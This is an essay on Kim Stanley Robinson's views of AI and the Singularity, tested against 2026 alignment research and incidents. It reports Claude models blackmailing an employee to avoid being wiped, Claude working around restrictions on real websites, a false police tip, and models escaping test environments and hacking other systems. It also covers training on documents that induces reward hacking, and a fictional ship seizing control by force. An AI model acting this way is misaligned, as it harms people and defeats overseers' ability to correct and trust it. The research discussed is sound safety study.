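# Kim Stanley Robinson on artificial intelligence and the Singularity

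## Who Robinson is and why he objects to the name "artificial intelligence"

Kim Stanley Robinson is an American science fiction novelist. In *It's Science Over Capitalism*, Bradley counts more than twenty novels across almost four decades. His best-known work is the Mars trilogy, written in the 1990s, in which settlers transform Mars over several centuries and argue about what kind of society to build there. His later novels include *The Years of Rice and Salt*; *2312*; *Aurora* (2015), set on a generation ship (a starship so slow that the people who arrive are descendants of those who left); and *The Ministry for the Future* (2020), about climate change.

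Since that last book, Robinson has been as much a public voice on climate as a novelist. He was an invited speaker at COP26, the United Nations climate conference, in Glasgow in 2021, and he attended COP30 in Brazil in 2025. In early 2026 he told the newsletter sammatey (2026) about a group at Oxford that has taken the novel's name and holds about three events a year.

Most of what Robinson has said about artificial intelligence comes from interviews with journalists. He made these remarks off the cuff over about ten years, during which both the machines and his opinions changed. He disputes the name and a prediction that often goes with it, the Singularity, in which machines improve themselves so fast that humans can no longer foresee or steer events.

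### Three versions of the Singularity

The British mathematician I. J. Good, who broke codes with Alan Turing during the Second World War, gave the argument its usual form in 1965. He imagined "a machine that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man", which later writers call a superintelligence. Good reasoned that because designing machines is itself intellectual work, such a machine could design a better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The repeated process of AI building better AI is now called recursive self-improvement.

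Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist, popularised the word "Singularity". In a 1993 paper for a NASA symposium, he expected the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and the end of "the human era" shortly after. Past that point, he thought, the old rules would no longer apply and nobody could predict much about what came next. Popular Science's *The End Is A.I* quotes the paper at length and mocks it.

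The inventor Ray Kurzweil sees the Singularity as part of a much longer trend. He holds that technological progress grows exponentially because each generation of tools helps to build the next. The book chapter *Machines of Loving Grace*, which is sceptical of him, reports his predictions that by 2029 an AI will be able to do everything a human can, and that by 2045 people will merge with machines, multiplying human intelligence a billionfold.

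Robinson says there will be no Singularity, but his quarrel begins a step earlier, with the word "intelligence".

### From "fuzzy" to public relations

In *Sci-fi icon Kim Stanley Robinson*, an interview published in Nature on 16 December 2024, Robinson calls "artificial intelligence" a public-relations name and suggests "extremely rapid computation", "assisted data analysis" or "cognitive prosthesis" instead. The headline quotes his complaint that "there's so much bad fiction about anthropomorphizing AI". Anthropomorphizing means attributing human thoughts, feelings or wishes to something that may not have them. All three of his alternatives discourage this. A pocket calculator can do rapid computation, and "assisted" and "prosthesis" both imply a person who does the thinking with help.

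Robinson was less sure of himself about nine years earlier. In *A.I., Poetry, and the Generational Divide*, a Barnes & Noble interview from when *Aurora* was his newest book, he admitted that he knew little about AI and doubted that anybody knew much more, since "the terms are fuzzy". He granted that the name was partly true, since existing machines were artificial and, because they computed very quickly, "in some ways intelligent". But he objected that their procedures had little to do with how humans think, which made the words for them deceptive.

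Robinson's earlier remarks already outlined his later position, including the point about speed. At first, though, he treated the term as fuzzy without blaming anyone for it. When he later described it as a public-relations name, he implied that someone was behind it and gained from the confusion.

There is decent evidence that the word "intelligence" has misled people. Ramez Naam, a novelist and technologist, told Popular Science that fifty years earlier, anyone asked to picture the first computer to beat a human at chess would have imagined a mind that could also write poetry and tell right from wrong. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, only played chess. People had heard "intelligence" and assumed the other abilities of a person would come with it. Naam also concluded that engineers were only building better specialised systems. That conclusion is now outdated, since a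 single language model can write stories, give medical and financial advice and work through a company's email.

Robinson also grew more critical of the tests for machine intelligence. The Turing test, proposed by Alan Turing, judges a machine by whether its conversation passes for a human's. The Winograd schema tests ordinary knowledge of the world with questions like this: if a trophy does not fit in a suitcase because "it" is too big, which of the two is too big? Robinson told Barnes & Noble that computers might come to pass both tests as the illusion of a consciousness grew stronger. He added that perhaps the tests were low bars, but he was not sure. In 2023 he no longer expressed that doubt, saying the Turing test "is a very low bar. It always has been."

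### The mirror

That remark comes from Seldon Crisis, Joel McKinnon's podcast about Isaac Asimov's Foundation novels. Audible dates the episode 28 February 2023, when chatbots were new to the public and one had just alarmed people. A New York Times journalist had got Microsoft's Bing chatbot to talk about stealing nuclear codes, and it had told him it loved him. McKinnon asked whether our culture, with its many dystopias, had already prompted machines to talk this way.

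Robinson agreed at once. He said a chatbot holds a mirror up to nature and reflects a heap of human stories in which dystopias outnumber utopias by about 1,000 to 1, though he added that it might be 100 to 1 and that he did not know. In his account, when someone asks the program what it wants, it goes through the essays, "warning editorials" and science fiction about artificial intelligence, and answers that it plans to seize the world and destroy it. Robinson said the program had been "trained to want" this but "doesn't want it". Even the declaration of love had precedents in robot-wife stories of the 1940s by Lester del Rey and Asimov. Robinson was not shocked by any of this and called it predictable.

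The argument makes two claims, and either could be true without the other. The first is that hostile talk from a machine comes from hostile text about machines. The second is that such talk means nothing, because there is no wish behind it.

Robinson also said that the program goes into "a vast database" and is "merely doing a file search", which is wrong. A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, then trained further to answer and act. In the first stage, pretraining, the program predicts the next token (a word or fragment of a word) in a passage, and an algorithm adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, to make the correct token slightly more likely. After many repetitions, only the weights remain. When a user types a question, the program uses the weights to calculate how likely each possible next token is, picks one, appends it and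 repeats the process.

The sizes involved show why this cannot be a search. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, built models with 6.9 billion weights and trained them on 550 billion tokens. At two bytes a weight, such a model takes up about 14 gigabytes, while the text would need something like two terabytes. Scraps of it may survive word for word, but the library as a whole is gone. (Bing's chatbot did sit on top of a search engine and could look things up. It still composed its sentences in this way.)

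Developers then train the model further, in a stage called post-training that Robinson leaves out of his account. Tice and colleagues trained their models on 2.15 million sample conversations and then on 270,000 pairs of answers in which one was better than the other. Commercial developers do much more post-training than this.

The difference between searching files and using learned weights matters for the causal half of Robinson's argument. In a file search, a thousand dystopias outweigh one utopia, and deleting a file removes its influence. With learned weights, neither is guaranteed. A small amount of text may have a large effect if it comes late in training or is closely relevant to the case, and text may affect what a program does in situations that no story described. "Trained to want" is much more accurate than "file search", and researchers can test that claim.

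### What the experiments found

Robinson told McKinnon that British science fiction takes a friendlier view of machine minds than American science fiction does, partly because of Iain Banks. As a test, he proposed restricting a chatbot to the British magazine *Interzone*, without the American magazines, to see whether its answers changed. He added, "I bet people will run it someday."

Tice and colleagues have run something close to this, training four models that differed only in the text about AI in their training data. They trained the first on ordinary web text and the second on web text with most discussion of AI filtered out, including evil fictional machines such as HAL 9000. The third was trained on the ordinary text plus invented documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behave badly, and the fourth on the same proportion of documents in which they behave well. The invented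 documents included news articles, research papers, science fiction passages and film plots. The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it two courses of action, one of them misaligned, meaning contrary to what its developers intend, such as deceiving its overseers or avoiding being shut down. Some questions covered scenarios described in the invented documents, while others were drawn from textbooks and had no corresponding documents.

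| What the model read about AI | Misaligned choices, scenarios in the documents | Misaligned choices, new scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad-AI documents added | 51% | 40% |
| Good-AI documents added | 9% | 6% |

The second row is Robinson's best support. Removing what people write about AI makes the model pick the bad option noticeably less often on both sets of questions. The effect in the third row is weaker than he would expect, since extra hostile text added six points where it matched the test and nothing where it did not. The fourth row contradicts the 1,000 to 1 arithmetic, because an addition of about 1% outweighed everything the model had learned from the web.

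After post-training, and with a prompt asking for helpful, harmless and honest behaviour, the model trained on ordinary text still chose badly 34% of the time, against 9% for the one with good examples. The model with added bad examples did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model which has seen plenty of bad behaviour may be easier to train out of it, though the harm lasted when they added the bad documents only late in training. These are small models answering two-option questions, and the researchers lacked the resources to repeat the training runs to see how much results vary by chance. I would put more weight on the direction of the large effects than on the six points.

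An earlier experiment found a similar pattern in a narrower behaviour, reward hacking, which means getting a high score by cheating instead of doing the task as intended. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (January 2025), Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models made by the AI company Anthropic on invented documents stating that Claude, Anthropic's assistant, is prone to reward hacking. The documents discussed cheating but included no examples of it. In the largest model, the rate of cheating rose from 4.7% to 9.1%, while documents that described an honest Claude lowered it to 3.5%. One model in the series showed no increase, and the researchers did not know why. Realistic further training then removed nearly all of the most serious effects, such as tampering with the code that grades the answers, but some milder ones remained.

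Anthropic has since adopted something very like Robinson's explanation for a failure in its own models. In a test using a fictional scenario, its Claude 4 models read a company's email, learned that an employee was about to wipe them and was having an affair, and often resorted to blackmail. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"* (2026) quotes the company blaming "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes the failure to safety training that covered chat but hardly any tasks in which the model acts by itself. In situations the training hadn't covered, according to the paper, the model treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and fell back on what it had learned about how AIs in stories behave. Consistent with this explanation,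 misaligned behaviour in a related test was more frequent when the AI had a name other than Claude.

Further training on documents about how Claude should behave, mixed with stories about admirable AIs, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. This shows that stories can repair the behaviour, but not that they caused it, since Kutasov and colleagues never trained a comparable model without the science fiction. They suggest the science fiction only as a likely cause.

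Two papers from September 2026 point to opposite limits of the mirror comparison. *Story Imprinting* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 short stories that contain no machines and in which one person helps another. In 100 of the stories, the helper is insulted and starts giving subtly harmful advice. The trained model gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations in which the user insulted it, and in none where the user stayed polite. Without those 100 stories, the rate after an insult was 0.9%. The model also picked up traits more readily from helpful, courteous characters, who resembled it. Since a model can learn how to behave from any story with people in it, comparing only robot dystopias with robot utopias leaves out most of the stories that could shape it.

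*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily such lessons can be undone. The researchers trained a model on 190 million tokens about an invented trading charter, then on 8,192 examples in which obeying the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When the researchers changed 164 of the examples (2%) to favour profit, that rate fell to 13%. Yet in conversation the two versions were hard to tell apart and endorsed the charter about equally.

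That last detail both supports and complicates Robinson's case. He is right that a chatbot's talk about its wishes is poor evidence of what it will do. But that applies to pleasant talk as well as frightening talk, so somebody has to examine the chatbot's behaviour to judge whether it is safe.

His other claim, that the machine "doesn't want it", depends on what "want" means. In a second experiment in *Story Imprinting*, a character gave good advice about spreadsheets and never mentioned disliking them, but the character's body language hinted at it. After training on these stories, the assistant chose spreadsheet tasks less often. Training can therefore instil a want in the sense of a settled tendency to choose one thing over another. Robinson may well be right if wanting means a felt desire, which none of these experiments can detect.

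### What a new name would change

The main reply to Robinson's renaming is that arguments about AI risk depend on what a system can do and tends to do, not on whether it feels desire or is called intelligent. Good's 1965 definition is based on performance at intellectual tasks and does not mention consciousness. Similarly, in the blackmail test, a program that can read email, work out a threat and send it is a problem for the employee whether or not it is conscious, and calling it a cognitive prosthesis does not change that.

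Robinson could answer that names affect what people will believe without evidence, and the chess example supports this. That is a good reason to ask for evidence of each capability, but it is no reason to think the capability is missing.

His three names can be tested on work that Kutasov and colleagues described in May 2026, in which Claude wrote training material to correct its own behaviour. The model drafted requests for advice in the voice of people facing ethical difficulties, criticised and improved the drafts, and answered them. It then reread each exchange alongside the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how Claude should behave, and rewrote the answer. Training on three million tokens of this material cut the rate of misaligned behaviour from 22% to about 1% across three tests, which covered blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. Without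 the final rewriting, the rate was 19%.

"Extremely rapid computation" describes this accurately but explains very little. The computers were fast with or without the rewriting step, and the difference between 1% and 19% came from the quality of the answers.

"Assisted data analysis" fits better, since checking an exchange against a written standard is a kind of analysis. But most of what Claude produced was new dilemmas and new advice. It is also hard to say who was assisting whom, because the researchers designed the steps and measured the outcome, while Claude did nearly all the writing in between.

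"Cognitive prosthesis" is the best of the three names. It fits as long as the machine serves the purposes of whoever is using it. Here, people set the purpose and the standard, and the model let a small team produce far more careful prose than the team could have written by hand. The researchers did this work because Claude had not served its users' purposes in the tests. When told that it was about to be wiped, it had turned on the people it worked for.

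## His case against the Singularity

Robinson could be right that AI is badly named and still be wrong about its future, since a machine's name doesn't affect how fast it can improve itself. He gave his reasons for expecting no Singularity in interviews and one essay between about 2012 and 2019, before ChatGPT made language models familiar. In early 2026 he told sammatey, speaking about public life in general, that the proper answer in 2021 might no longer be proper, so he may now hold some of these views less firmly.

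### Too many ifs

The earliest argument comes from an interview with Adam Ford, in which Robinson called the Singularity "a metaphor only". For a machine that powerful to evolve by itself, he said, "you have to postulate too many 'ifs' coming right". 33rd Square's *Kim Stanley Robinson Discusses Utopia, The Singularity and Transhumanism* (2013) reported the interview that July, but it probably took place in December 2012, because KimStanleyRobinson.info's *List of interviews* gives that date for a talk with Ford at a transhumanist conference.

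Robinson named none of the ifs in the remarks that 33rd Square quotes, but they could include these five. AI would have to become good at AI research, and its discoveries would have to speed up the work noticeably. Each improvement would have to make the next one easier, the supply of chips and electricity would have to keep up, and nobody with the power to stop the process could use it. If each condition had a 70% chance of being met, independently of the others, the chance of all five would be about 17%. Someone can therefore think each step likely and the whole unlikely, which is a fair point against anyone who presents the Singularity as one smooth curve.

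But the steps are probably not independent. Suppose machine intelligence is equally likely to be an easy problem, where each step has a 95% chance of success, or a hard one, where each has a 45% chance. Each step still has a 70% chance overall, but the chance that all five succeed is now 40%, because success at one step is evidence that the others will succeed too. Early success can also make later steps less likely to succeed. For example, if AI visibly speeds up research, governments may become more likely to step in.

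The multiplication also assumes there is only one way to succeed. If there were three independent ways, such as larger language models, a learning method nobody has found yet and a computer simulation of a human brain, and each had a 17% chance of working, the chance that at least one would work is 42%.

In *What Could Happen If We Did Things Right*, a 2015 radio interview, Paulson asked Robinson whether a computer might write a modern *Ulysses*. Robinson replied that it would take a quantum computer, a machine that uses quantum mechanics to do certain calculations far faster. It would have to get through a great many novels, he said, and work out from them how stories are told. He described existing AI as an adding machine that goes very fast, though he also said he had stopped scoffing at it and become a "recent convert" to finding it interesting. Developers have since trained language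 models in much the way he described, using ordinary chips rather than the quantum computer he thought necessary, though this has not produced a new *Ulysses*.

Steps that have already happened drop out of the calculation. If two of the five are done, the remaining three give 34%, and if three are done, the remaining two give 49%.

Good forecasters have gone wrong by multiplying probabilities in this way. In August 2015 Nate Silver divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages, gave him a 50% chance at each and arrived at 2%, but Trump won the nomination. Almost any outcome will look improbable if a forecaster divides the path to it into enough stages.

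### Curves that level off

Robinson put his case most fully in *What a Science Fiction Writer Knows about Predicting the Future*, an essay published in Scientific American in about 2016. He argues that very little in biology or human culture keeps changing at a constant rate, so people who extend a recent trend into the future will usually be wrong. He prefers the S-shaped logistic curve. Deer that reach a new island, for example, multiply quickly at first, then more slowly as they use up the food. He thinks Moore's law, the steady shrinking of the parts on computer chips, is only the steep middle of such a curve. He had told the Guardian much the same in 2015, saying that a curve that simply keeps rising heads for "infinity and physical impossibility". Kimon reprints these remarks in *AURORA*.

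The mathematics supports Robinson on the shape of the curve but doesn't determine how high the ceiling is. On a logistic curve, the per-capita growth rate at any moment is r(1 − N/K), where N is the present size, K is the ceiling and r is the rate with unlimited room. When the deer have reached 1% of the ceiling, they still multiply at 99% of the full rate, and nobody counting them could tell that a ceiling exists. At half of the ceiling, the rate has halved. His argument therefore depends on K, which is almost impossible to estimate from the early part of the curve. A biologist can estimate K for deer by measuring the grass, but nobody knows how to do the equivalent for machine intelligence. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, so physics permits at least that much intelligence on that little power, and there is no obvious reason why the ceiling should be only slightly above human intelligence.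 A Singularity requires only that events move beyond what humans can foresee, which could happen with intelligence that is far from infinite.

### The distance to Tau Ceti

The essay also contains a blunter rule, "if it can't happen, it won't happen". Robinson applies it first to travel to other stars. He told Barnes & Noble that if the distance from the Earth to the Sun were one metre, Tau Ceti, one of the closest stars, would be 800 kilometres away. (Tau Ceti is 11.9 light-years from us, so the figure is nearer 750, but the difference doesn't affect his argument.) On the same scale, Mars would never be more than three metres from us, and Voyager 1, the most distant object people have launched, would have travelled about 170 metres since 1977. Robinson said that a quantitative difference that large becomes a qualitative one.

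Robinson told Paulson that a starship moving at a tenth of the speed of light would take about two centuries to arrive, and that the fuel for slowing down would make up some 90% of its weight. The essay also cites cosmic radiation and the human body's need for bacteria that only a living planet can supply. *Hold the Starships* includes a spring 2019 email exchange with Nadis in which Robinson conceded that his judgment might be wrong, but said he had based it on well-understood physics, biology and ecology. Someone who disagrees could challenge specific points, for example by proposing a faster engine or better shielding.

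Robinson writes that the prediction of the Singularity "ignores many realities of the brain, computers, will, agency and history", but he doesn't say which realities or how large an obstacle they are.

The time each doubling of AI's ability to do research takes, compared with the doubling before, could serve the same purpose as the 800 kilometres. If the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes 80% as long as the last, ten doublings, or a thousandfold improvement, take about four and a half years. If each takes 125% as long, they take 33 years. The first case looks much like what Good had in mind, while the second would leave people decades to adjust. Unlike the distance to a star, the ratio can change along the way, and it must eventually rise if there is a ceiling. A good argument that it already exceeds 100% would support Robinson's position more than any list of ifs.

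### AI research at Anthropic in 2026

In November 2026, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, drawing on the company's internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Readers cannot check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers accelerate.

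In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic used ratings from its own models to estimate that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. On 10 November, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold for AI-accelerated progress in its safety policy. The threshold covers both expected and observed acceleration, and the company said it was relying on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

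AI is now good enough at AI research to speed it up, which meets the first two conditions listed above. The third condition, that each improvement makes the next one easier, is still uncertain. A pace that has doubled once may stay at that level. Researchers would need to see several doublings in a row to show that each takes less time than the last.

The 26% needs similar care. If AI did that share of the work instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, the whole would go only 1.35 times as fast. (METR's larger figure presumably includes AI's help with work that people lead.) By the same reckoning, AI would have to do 90% of the work for a tenfold speed-up and 99% for a hundredfold one. The share rose very quickly in six months, but if the last few per cent consist of judgments that only people can make, the time those take will limit the overall speed-up.

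Robinson's remark to Ford about fast self-improvement looks less convincing now than when he made it, but it has not been refuted. AI is helping to build better AI, with people still part of the process, and nobody has shown that this will lead to runaway self-improvement.

### Machines that move on

Robinson gave Ford a fallback argument that the Singularity, if it happened, would probably be harmless. Even if machines did learn to improve themselves, he thought they would probably ignore us and move on, leaving people in their animal state. He compared this outcome to Arthur C. Clarke's 1953 novel *Childhood's End*.

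Arthur C. Clarke's *Childhood's End* is an odd book to choose. At the end, the children who have outgrown humanity consume the Earth as they leave, without any malice toward the last man alive, who watches the planet dissolve under him.

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro turned this kind of worry into a general argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). Whatever a machine's goal is, it will usually achieve more with extra energy and materials, and it will achieve nothing if someone switches it off. A sufficiently capable machine therefore has a reason to gather resources and protect itself, even if it has no feelings about people. Robinson should find this easy to accept, because he has spent much of his career describing similar behavior in humans. His essay warns that people may be causing the sixth great mass extinction. We harm other species mostly by taking their habitat for farms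 and roads, and hardly ever out of hostility.

Some facts support Robinson's view. The Earth receives about one part in two billion of the Sun's light, so a machine that wanted energy and could leave would find far more of it elsewhere. Leaving would also be easier for a machine than for us, since Robinson's objections to starships concern living passengers, and he told Nadis that a tiny robotic probe was a different case. But a machine would have to build its first factories and rockets here, out of things people are using. It might also send a copy of itself away and remain here. Its indifference would be safe for people only if it wanted little, if it could get what it wanted more easily elsewhere, or if people could refuse it. Robinson gave no reason to expect any of these.

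### Responsible, but in control?

Robinson's best-known statement on the subject comes from an interview with Dave Haeselin for *Public Books*. The interview appeared after *Aurora* was published in 2015 and no later than 7 March 2017, when KimStanleyRobinson.info's *Utopia Against Finance, Cli-Fi, Green Earth and New York 2140* (2017) quoted it. As reprinted in e-flux Conversations' *Kim Stanley Robinson on AI and the future of history*, Robinson says that talking computers "will still be tools". He says they won't be conscious as human brains are or in a good position to act in the world, though he then remembers that the ship's computer in *Aurora* acts fairly effectively. He still concludes that "There will be no Singularity" and that people will remain "the responsible parties when it comes to history".

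Robinson could be entirely right about responsibility and a Singularity could still happen, because the Singularity is a prediction about control, the ability to foresee an outcome and prevent it. Someone can have to answer for an outcome without having that ability. A shipping company, for example, is responsible for its tanker even when the rudder has jammed.

In its October 2026 report *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, Anthropic gave the example of Claude taking actions that nobody intended on real websites during tests and internal work. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Fortune described one case that month in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*. In July, a small model called Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent false information to a Philadelphia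 police site about unsolved murders. The tip ended up as spam, and the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

Nobody doubts who was responsible. The complaint was about Anthropic's delay, and an apology from a program would not satisfy a police department. But Anthropic had not asked for the tip and did nothing about it for two months. It also no longer makes sense to say that these systems are badly placed to act in the world. *The Science Fictional Politics of Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Finn, 2026) refers to more serious cases, in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google got out of secure test environments and hacked into other companies' systems.

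This is still a long way from losing control of history. People lost control of particular actions for a while, but Anthropic judged the impact of its own incidents minimal. It also suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, which it could not have done if people had really lost control. The acceleration matters here because it leaves less time for correction, so a two-month delay is more serious when the models improve twice as fast. METR also concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration, so the people with the best view of the process had not described it accurately.

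In his essay, Robinson treats control as something people can lose. He traces the Singularity to Vernor Vinge's 1981 novella *True Names*, though Good's nonfiction argument is sixteen years older. Robinson reads the Singularity as science fiction, which he considers always partly a metaphor for the present. On this reading, "artificial intelligence" stands for science itself, a collective power that people built and now fear they cannot control, and in that sense "maybe the singularity has already happened!" He concludes that "we need to stay in charge of history", advice that would be pointless if he were certain that people would stay in charge whatever they did.

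### Heaven by other means

In the Public Books interview, Robinson says that clever people believe in the Singularity, which he finds implausible, because they want transcendence. Once people no longer expect a religious afterlife, he says, they transfer their yearning for one to the idea of humanity spreading through the cosmos, or to uploading, the hope of copying a mind into a computer and living on there.

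Robinson told Nadis that ordinary people used to take for granted that they had souls that would outlive their bodies. Science then produced a well-supported account in which the mind dies with the body. Many people still want to survive death, so they look for a new story that says they can, preferably one that sounds scientific. They find it in starships, which would let the species survive, and in uploading, which would let the individual survive. Robinson's objection is also partly moral. He told Ford that glasses, cars and trains were augmentation enough, and that wanting more was "a little weird, greedy and ungrateful".

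Robinson may well be right about the motive, but wanting something doesn't show that it won't happen. People longed to fly for thousands of years and then did. A motive can, however, make someone's testimony less valuable. If a man would predict the Singularity whether or not it was coming, his prediction isn't evidence for or against it. The same applies when the motive is money, as is more likely in a securities filing. Finn's subtitle is "The singularity is near, but the IPO is nearer." The financial motive is a reason to give METR's measurements more weight than Anthropic's expectations.

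The comparison also fits some believers much better than others. Robinson's description suits Kurzweil, who expects people to merge with machines. Good's 1965 argument does not depend on anyone living for ever, and it would still hold if uploading were impossible. Robinson separately objects that the idea of uploading badly misrepresents what we know about brains. The events of 2026 do not affect that objection, because neither METR's measurements of how fast models improve at well-specified tasks nor Claude's share of the research work brings anyone closer to moving a mind into a computer.

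A longing for heaven also doesn't obviously explain the people who expect a catastrophe. Gilman (2026), in *Immanentizing the Eschaton, Nerd Edition*, describes the resignation in September of Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training advanced models at OpenAI and Anthropic and accused the industry of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly backed him and put the chance of human extinction this decade above 10%. Robinson could stretch his theory to cover both men, since religions have last judgments as well as heavens, but the theory would then explain little because it would fit hope and dread equally well.

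When Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking warned about AI in the 2010s, Robinson wrote that he rolled his eyes, because success in business or physics does not qualify anyone to predict the future. Coxon and Hubinger have worked on the systems they are warning about, so Robinson can no longer dismiss the warnings as coming from experts in other fields. Their numbers may still be guesses, and Gilman agrees with a critic who thinks the 10% figure has no basis.

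## Machine minds in his novels

In his novels, Robinson gives machines much of what he denies them in interviews. His fictional computers keep people company, give orders and sometimes grieve. Nearly all of them are named Pauline. He told Seldon Crisis that he took the name from a Robert Browning poem, in which he remembered Pauline as a kind of guiding spirit. The Paulines are different characters. Robinson told Barnes & Noble that each novel has its own future history and that he reuses a few favourite ideas for fun.

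One Pauline plays a major role in *2312* (2012), as the critic Robert Christgau notes. People have settled much of the solar system and rely on quantum computers called qubes. Swan Er Hong, an artist from Mercury, carries Pauline inside her head and bickers with her. Someone wrecks Swan's home city with a swarm of pebbles, each too small for the defences to notice, launched on paths that converge on the city. Only a qube could have calculated the paths. The investigators learn that some qubes now have human-looking bodies and move among people, and it remains hard to tell how far these qubes act for themselves. Some people have grown so wary that they discuss their plans only in person, where no qube can hear. At the end, the investigators round up the humanoid qubes and send them out of the solar system.

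### Learning to tell a story

The people in *Aurora* depend on their computer to stay alive, so they could not exile it. They number about two thousand, live in 24 enclosed landscapes copied from different parts of the Earth, and are 159 years into a 170-year voyage to Tau Ceti. Devi, the chief engineer, sits up at night talking to the ship, which answers in a voice said to be based on her dead mother's.

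In the excerpt from the novel that Public Radio International published, Robinson (2015) has Devi revising quantum mechanics with the ship's help. They work through what happens when a physicist measures one property of a system after another. If the first measurement leaves n_a independent possibilities, a second, compatible one leaves n_ab, and so on, with

n_a ≥ n_ab ≥ n_abc ≥ … ≥ 1,

until only one possibility remains. Later that night Devi asks the ship for a summary of the voyage. It has kept every recording but has no summary, so she orders it to write a narrative that includes "all the important particulars". When it asks how, she tells it to "Take your goddamn superposition and collapse it!" (A superposition is a combination of several possible states, and a measurement leaves just one of them.)

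The comparison in the joke partly holds, because a narrator also starts with many possible accounts and rules most of them out, choice by choice. But a physicist has to decide which property to measure, and can't use the equations to tell which one is worth measuring. The ship has the same problem on a huge scale. A single camera running for 170 years records about 1.5 million hours, and the ship has thousands of cameras and other sensors.

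Robinson told Lewin (2015), in *Going Interstellar*, that Devi's order is "a terrible request", because no algorithm can determine what matters in a story. Robinson himself had worked on that problem for almost forty years. The ship's first attempts are comically bad. In his Strange Horizons review, Adam Morgan quotes Devi telling the ship to get to the point and the ship replying that there are many points. She advises it to vary its methods, look up narrative theory and read some novels. Robinson told Seldon Crisis that the ship has to work out what people find significant and then look for that in its records.

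The ship also struggles with metaphor, which it is tempted to give up as "slapdash" until it learns that all human language may depend on metaphor. Christgau lists the idioms that later creep into its prose, including "close but no cigar", which the ship wrongly thinks alliterates. Robinson told Paulson that the ship's chapters retrace the history of the novel. At first the ship reports only what its cameras show and does not guess at anyone's thoughts. By its last chapter it is writing its own stream of consciousness in the manner of Joyce or Woolf.

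Robinson had not originally planned to have the ship narrate. He told Seldon Crisis that the early drafts had turned into a kind of prison novel and were depressing him, until he dreamed that the ship said to him, "I need to be the narrator of this novel." He woke up, wrote it down, groaned, and rewrote everything except the first and last chapters. He had to give up his usual technique, in which the narrator moves in and out of the characters' thoughts. Readers have to work out what the people feel from what the ship observes, and he admitted to Cokinos, in *On Recreating Earth*, that not all of them enjoy it.

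### The ship takes charge

The destination turns out to be deadly. The travellers cannot agree on whether to try another moon or go home, and they begin killing each other. The ship, which until then has watched and advised, locks the doors between the landscapes and puts out fires with artificial rain. When people ask what gives it the right, it answers in a thousand voices, just below the volume that causes pain: "WE ARE THE RULE OF LAW". The ship mediates, and the two sides agree to part. Nearly half stay behind, and the rest, including Devi's daughter Freya, turn back towards the Earth.

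Nobody elected the ship or told it to do this. Robinson calls machines tools in interviews, but in his novel a machine settles the most important political dispute by force, and he presents this as a good thing. The passengers are lucky that the ship judges well, because they would have no way to overrule it if it were wrong. For that reason, a real system that did the same would alarm most people who worry about AI, even if it meant well.

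The return is dangerous because the ship has too little fuel to slow down. It slows instead by swinging past the sun and the giant planets, a manoeuvre that Robinson checked with friends at NASA. Fifteen people die during the harshest deceleration, and seven more die later in their sleep. "So sorry; so sorry", the ship writes. It delivers the survivors to Earth and then burns up on one last pass around the sun.

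The ship calls itself "we" for nearly all of its account, reasoning that an "I" is only what a collection of subroutines pretends to be. As far as Robinson could remember, it says "I" in its last sentence. He told Seldon Crisis that hardly any readers had mentioned the change to him.

Joel McKinnon, the podcast's host, complained that Robinson had given birth to a conscious being and then thrown it in the fire. Robinson answered that everything conscious dies, and that the ship's power would have run out in another four or five hundred years anyway. His main reason was that he wanted Freya and her father to be orphans on a confusing planet, without the comfort of thinking, "Ship will sort this out for us." He compared it to a birth in which the mother dies.

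This helps explain the earlier takeover. The passengers have lived under a wise and powerful guardian, and Robinson removes it so that they have to manage for themselves, as he wants readers to. But removing it also spares him the harder story of how a society would live with such a mind permanently. McKinnon asked whether he had considered letting the ship settle into orbit around Saturn and talk with the rest of humanity. Robinson agreed that it would be interesting but said he had wanted a single clear line. He avoids the harder story in both novels, since people expel the humanoid machines at the end of *2312* and the sun destroys the ship in *Aurora*.

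### Is it conscious?

When asked in 2023 about the ship's death, Robinson said the ship was alive, or "let's say it was", because it ran itself and was conscious. He had denied this of talking computers in an earlier Public Books interview, reprinted by e-flux Conversations. In that interview, he noticed the conflict with *Aurora* and explained that he had been imagining a quantum computer, which might never exist. He said this "gave me license" to make it far faster and more complex than any machine likely in our time.

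The two positions are compatible if he was talking about different machines. His denials concern present and near-future computers, while the ship exists more than five centuries in the future. He made the same distinction to Paulson in 2015, though confusingly. He said that the ship has access only to "its own internal states", and in his next answer he said of the computing of the time, "There are no internal states." It is also unclear whether he ever ruled out machine consciousness altogether. He told Lewin that he had "never believed in artificial intelligence" and still believed in it less than most science fiction writers did, which describes how much he doubted it.

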